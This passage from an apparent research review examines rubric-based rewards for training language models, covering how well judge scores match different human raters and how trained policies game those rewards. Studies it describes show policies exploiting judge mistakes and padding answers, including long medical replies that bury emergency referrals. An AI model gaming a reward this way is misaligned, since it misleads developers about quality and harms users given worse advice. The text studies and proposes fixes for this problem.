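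The difference in averages is harmless in GRPO if it is the same for every page written for a prompt. A more serious limitation is that the pages came from one weak and one strong model responding to eight prompts, so the correlations partly reflect how easy it is to tell the two models apart. *CogEvol* doesn't report correlations separately for each prompt. It also chose the judges' instructions based on agreement with human ratings, so agreement may be lower on new pages. The ratings appear to come from one person, so there is no estimate of how well people agree with one another.

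These correlations are higher than LLM-Rubric's 0.35 on real conversations, but the tasks and the range of quality differed too much for a fair comparison.

### Which people the scores match

A judge can agree well with one group of people and not at all with another. SummEval has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, who scored the same summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan compared both with the scores of Qwen2.5-32B:

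| Comparison | Correlation across the four criteria |
|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not answering at random. Their average ratings were also about as reliable as the experts', so the correction for human disagreement described earlier would not reveal a problem. But raters who agree may still be judging something other than the quality a developer wants to measure.

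Combining the criteria doesn't bring the crowdworkers into agreement with the experts either. Their overall scores correlated at only 0.068. As Narayanan increased the judge model's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its average correlation with the crowdworkers stayed below 0.06.

The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the news article, but hardly at all on which system summarised it. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the differences between articles would cancel out, and the ratings would barely help to determine which summary to reinforce.

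Narayanan can't identify why the groups differ. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once and independently. This difference in procedure may explain some of the gap.

Professional knowledge can also lead people to prefer different answers. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians judged 7,034 pairs of medical answers that already had preference labels from ordinary users. The physicians agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.47) and even less with the users.

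*JudgeProfile* examined what preferred answers had in common across 17 datasets by having 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. The more verbose answer tended to be preferred in Nectar but rejected in PPE Best-of-K, so no single weight on verbosity can fit both. This reversal doesn't reflect a disagreement between two groups of people, because Nectar's labels come from AI preferences and PPE Best-of-K's come from a benchmark's own standard. Only nine of the 17 datasets have human labels.

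Fitting separate weights to each dataset raised the judges' average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The improvement was about 4 points when the researchers left out one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style.

The judges' criterion scores needed less adjustment than their priorities. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had made consistently. Agreement was lower on some of the most important attributes: 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for whether the final answer was correct.

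Seven human raters showed the same pattern. On 21 pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them, two raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. Better criterion scores would do little to resolve these disagreements, because the raters already saw the same differences between the answers but valued them differently.

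## What training on the combined reward does to that match

A reward can rank existing answers almost exactly as people do and still lead to worse answers when used for training, because training changes the answers. Suppose an answer has substance s and padding x, people value it at s − 0.5x, and the reward is s + 0.5x. Suppose also that among existing answers s and x are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The reward then correlates with people's judgement at 0.98 and ranks 94% of pairs as people do. But if training raises substance by 0.5 and padding by 4, the reward rises by 2.5 while the value people place on the answers falls by 1.5.

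A policy can gain reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, by doing harm that the rubric doesn't penalise, or by collecting easy points to make up for a hard criterion it misses.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolated the judge's mistakes by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with a weighted sum as the reward and either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then marked the same answers on the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of their weight all three frontier models rejected.

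With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most new credit late in training was undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

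Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion (36% of cases), answers that merely implied the required content (35%), and answers on the right topic that lacked the specific claim (29%).

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

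gap = log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)

The gap, averaged over tokens, is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. Its correlation with the frontier models' scores was 0.91 to 0.97 over each training run. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

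### Hiding criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies a criterion earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore hide a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They score all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

Let f be the share of hidden criteria and δ_ik the difference between rollout i's score on criterion k and the group's average. If each criterion is hidden independently, the rollout's weighted lead over the group has

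mean = (1 − f) Σ w_k δ_ik

variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_ik²

On average, hiding criteria only shrinks every lead by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. But it makes a lead that depends on one criterion less reliable than a lead spread across several. With half the criteria hidden, a lead of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.25 if four criteria contribute equally. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

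They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked its answers to new prompts every 20 steps. Without dropout, Sonnet's score on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table shows Sonnet's scores:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
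|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. If a developer had kept the best checkpoint, dropout would have added at most 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science, although finding that checkpoint requires a judge that costs 20 times as much. The medical gains may also be due to chance. With a 4-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1.

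Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is hidden, another can still reward the same exploit. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is hidden with a probability of 0.5, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and scores late in training were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent hiding. But in the one setting with two runs of each kind, hiding similar criteria together scored higher in one comparison and lower in the other.

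Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the rollouts. Its late medical score was 27.0, lower than that of the run with no adjustment, though they left out its smoothing and category balancing.

### Better coverage, less appropriate answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on two sets of medical criteria moved in opposite directions under the same evaluation judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts with long rubrics, using a weighted sum as the reward, then tested it on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

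Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell similarly in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores, and no clinicians judged the answers. On HealthBench's physician-labelled cases, DeepSeek agreed with physicians slightly less well than the average physician did (F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65). It was weakest on criteria about complex responses, which is a concern because the policy's answers were nearly four times as long after training. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which is about not burying the referral in text.

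A weighted sum encourages the policy to compensate for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones, because the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on its difficulty. Recognising an emergency may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink fluids, which needs no clinical reasoning. A policy that often misses the emergency can therefore raise its reward fastest by adding reminders. In a fixed set of answers, compensation only affects how they are ranked, but during training the policy can learn to do it.

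The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scoring the results. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by only 0.3 points and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, both smaller changes than the 1.1-point rise from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice and still score higher if it named one more relevant item.

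### Length, judge and distance from the original model

The researchers then changed other parts of the training while keeping the sum. The KL penalty in the table discourages the policy from moving away from the untrained model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
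| Different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. Length may still be part of the cause, since those answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong KL penalty recovered most of the loss, but largely by preventing the policy from learning. Appropriateness stayed low under the different weights, which tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no value to formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests.

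Scores from other judges also fell, but by different amounts. The appropriateness score given by GPT-5.6-luna fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4, while the score from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell only 8.2 points. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the medical pairs where it picked a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

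### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to divide each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. The model does this once per prompt, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends in a failure clause, which states a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts.

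In the earlier formula for grouped criteria, the incentive to improve on one criterion is its group's share of the total weight times the chance of meeting all the others in the group. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria in two groups of four. In one group, the policy meets one hard criterion with probability 0.1 and each of three easy ones with probability 0.9. With a plain sum, the incentive is 0.125 for every criterion. With grouping, it is 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36 for the hard criterion and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.04 for each easy one.

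In the edit test, ProRubric gave 2.2 points for naming an item, compared with 7.3 under the sum, and deducted 5.8 for the needless test. After training with ProRubric, coverage was 35.0 and appropriateness was 36.8, both higher than after training on the sum. The reply about the baby's fever fell to 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria.

Appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. One reason is that a high score in one group of criteria can offset a low score in another. In the paper's example, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. Only the first group concerns recognising the emergency, so an answer that fails it can still get 75% of the reward. Adding material also still raises the reward. In a subset of 35 medical cases, adding substantive material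 raised the ProRubric reward by 48.8 points and the plain sum by 41.4. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters.

### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. Even when GPT-OSS-120B had been the training judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. For these ratings, the judges had instructions to mark down long lists that contain errors, which may have lowered the longer answers' scores.

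The researchers found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the inclusion criteria but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the avoidance criteria.

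Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they did only one training run per setting. Overall quality fell less on HealthBench prompts (0.24 points, compared with 1.02). They link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's larger share of avoidance criteria, but that can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy had trained on the same rubrics as before and the judges rating overall quality weren't given HealthBench's criteria.

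*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also provides evidence that missing criteria matter. Its method adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than models trained on human-written rubrics alone. This shows that fixed rubrics omit useful criteria, but the paper doesn't test whether a different aggregation rule would have helped as much.

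*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the more direct evidence, because it changed how the judge's verdicts were combined while leaving the criteria's text alone. It also tried adding one criterion to every rubric, which asks that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking:

| Aggregation | Appropriateness | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
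| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | not tested |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Grouping the original criteria, without rewriting them, produced most of ProRubric's gain. That is good evidence that aggregation matters in medicine, but the comparison also changed the judge's task. The judge gave one verdict on a whole group instead of on each criterion, and may have applied a stricter standard. A judge giving one overall rating can also penalise faults that the rubric never mentions, so the success of overall ratings fits the missing-criteria explanation too. A cleaner test would collect a verdict on each criterion and multiply the verdicts in code. The hard gate that Lv and colleagues tried was closer to this and did worse than a plain sum, although it used a different structure.

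The results of adding the criterion support both explanations. Adding it under the sum gained 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gained 10.8, and the two together gained 17.1, nearly the total of their separate gains. A missing criterion and a faulty aggregation rule therefore seem to be largely separate problems, at least in medicine. Together, the two remedies recovered about 60% of the lost appropriateness, but this figure overstates the benefit of the added criterion, which is almost the same as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result.

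Aggregation explains less of the loss in science. Grouping the original criteria, asking for an overall rating, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 points, so the combination helped more than grouping alone.

### Where training improved the answers

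The reversal didn't occur in writing or dialogue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on these tasks with a weighted sum, and in blind comparisons both judges, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred them to the untrained model. The untrained model won at most 1.4% of decided pairs in writing, but in dialogue it won 24% when DeepSeek judged and 45% when GPT-5.6-luna did.

The writing policy's appropriateness rose by 16.0 points on the same four general criteria, even though adding unrequested material raised scores on the writing rubrics by 18.9 points, nearly as much as on the medical ones. An incentive to add material therefore doesn't by itself predict worse answers. Extra material may do less harm in a story or report than in medical advice, but the researchers leave the question open.

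In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek preferred the trained policy in 99% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. When DeepSeek assessed repetition separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, so it evidently gave their completeness more weight than their length. The judges disagreed about how much one quality should compensate for another, and a reader could reasonably agree with either.

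In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 321 prompts that tested instruction-following, each with about seven expert-written criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733.

This result shows that an additive reward need not make answers longer, but it is weak evidence that the answers improved. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts they used to report the gain, which inflates it. With new answers and GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. Training lasted only 50 steps, and the training score began to decline after the third of five passes through the data.

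Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested one kind of reward both before and during training. It combines a weighted rubric score, a program's checks of explicit constraints and a separate overall rating:

R = (s_rubric + s_code + α s_overall) / (2 + α)

The constant α sets how much the overall rating counts, and that rating can lower the reward for faults that no criterion covers. On RewardBench 2, a set of answers with known preferences, the combination scored 85.1, while the same judge without it scored 80.0. Training on the combined reward raised the scores of four policies on all five benchmarks, including two for writing and one for difficult general prompts. Both the ranking and the trained policies improved, but the training experiments didn't include a plain rubric sum for comparison.

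### What people thought of the trained answers

Few studies have asked people to compare a model's answers before and after rubric training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did so for research plans. They extracted research goals and rubrics of ten criteria from published papers and trained Qwen3-30B on them, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

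| Question | Experts who favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they favoured the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. So the experts preferred the trained model's plans, even though they found them less clear and more complicated. Similarly, model judges found trained answers more complete but less concise.

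The reward was an equally weighted sum, so training on a sum can produce answers that experts prefer. But Goel and colleagues also penalised plans longer than 750 words, after length grew sharply in early experiments. A criterion earned credit only if the relevant part of the plan also complied with seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. These guidelines make credit for every criterion conditional and cover some of what the rubric leaves out, so the result doesn't favour either explanation of the medical reversal.

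The researchers also stopped early, using the policy from step 100. After about 120 steps, the training judge's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The experts never saw plans from later in training, when superfluous details had begun to appear.

People preferred GEAR's answers in Lv and colleagues' blind comparison, but both policies compared had been trained, so the result can't show whether either improved on the original model. Model judges found the largest losses in medical advice, yet no published study appears to have had clinicians compare a policy's medical answers before and after training on a rubric sum. Goel and colleagues also trained a model on medical research goals, but only language models judged its plans.
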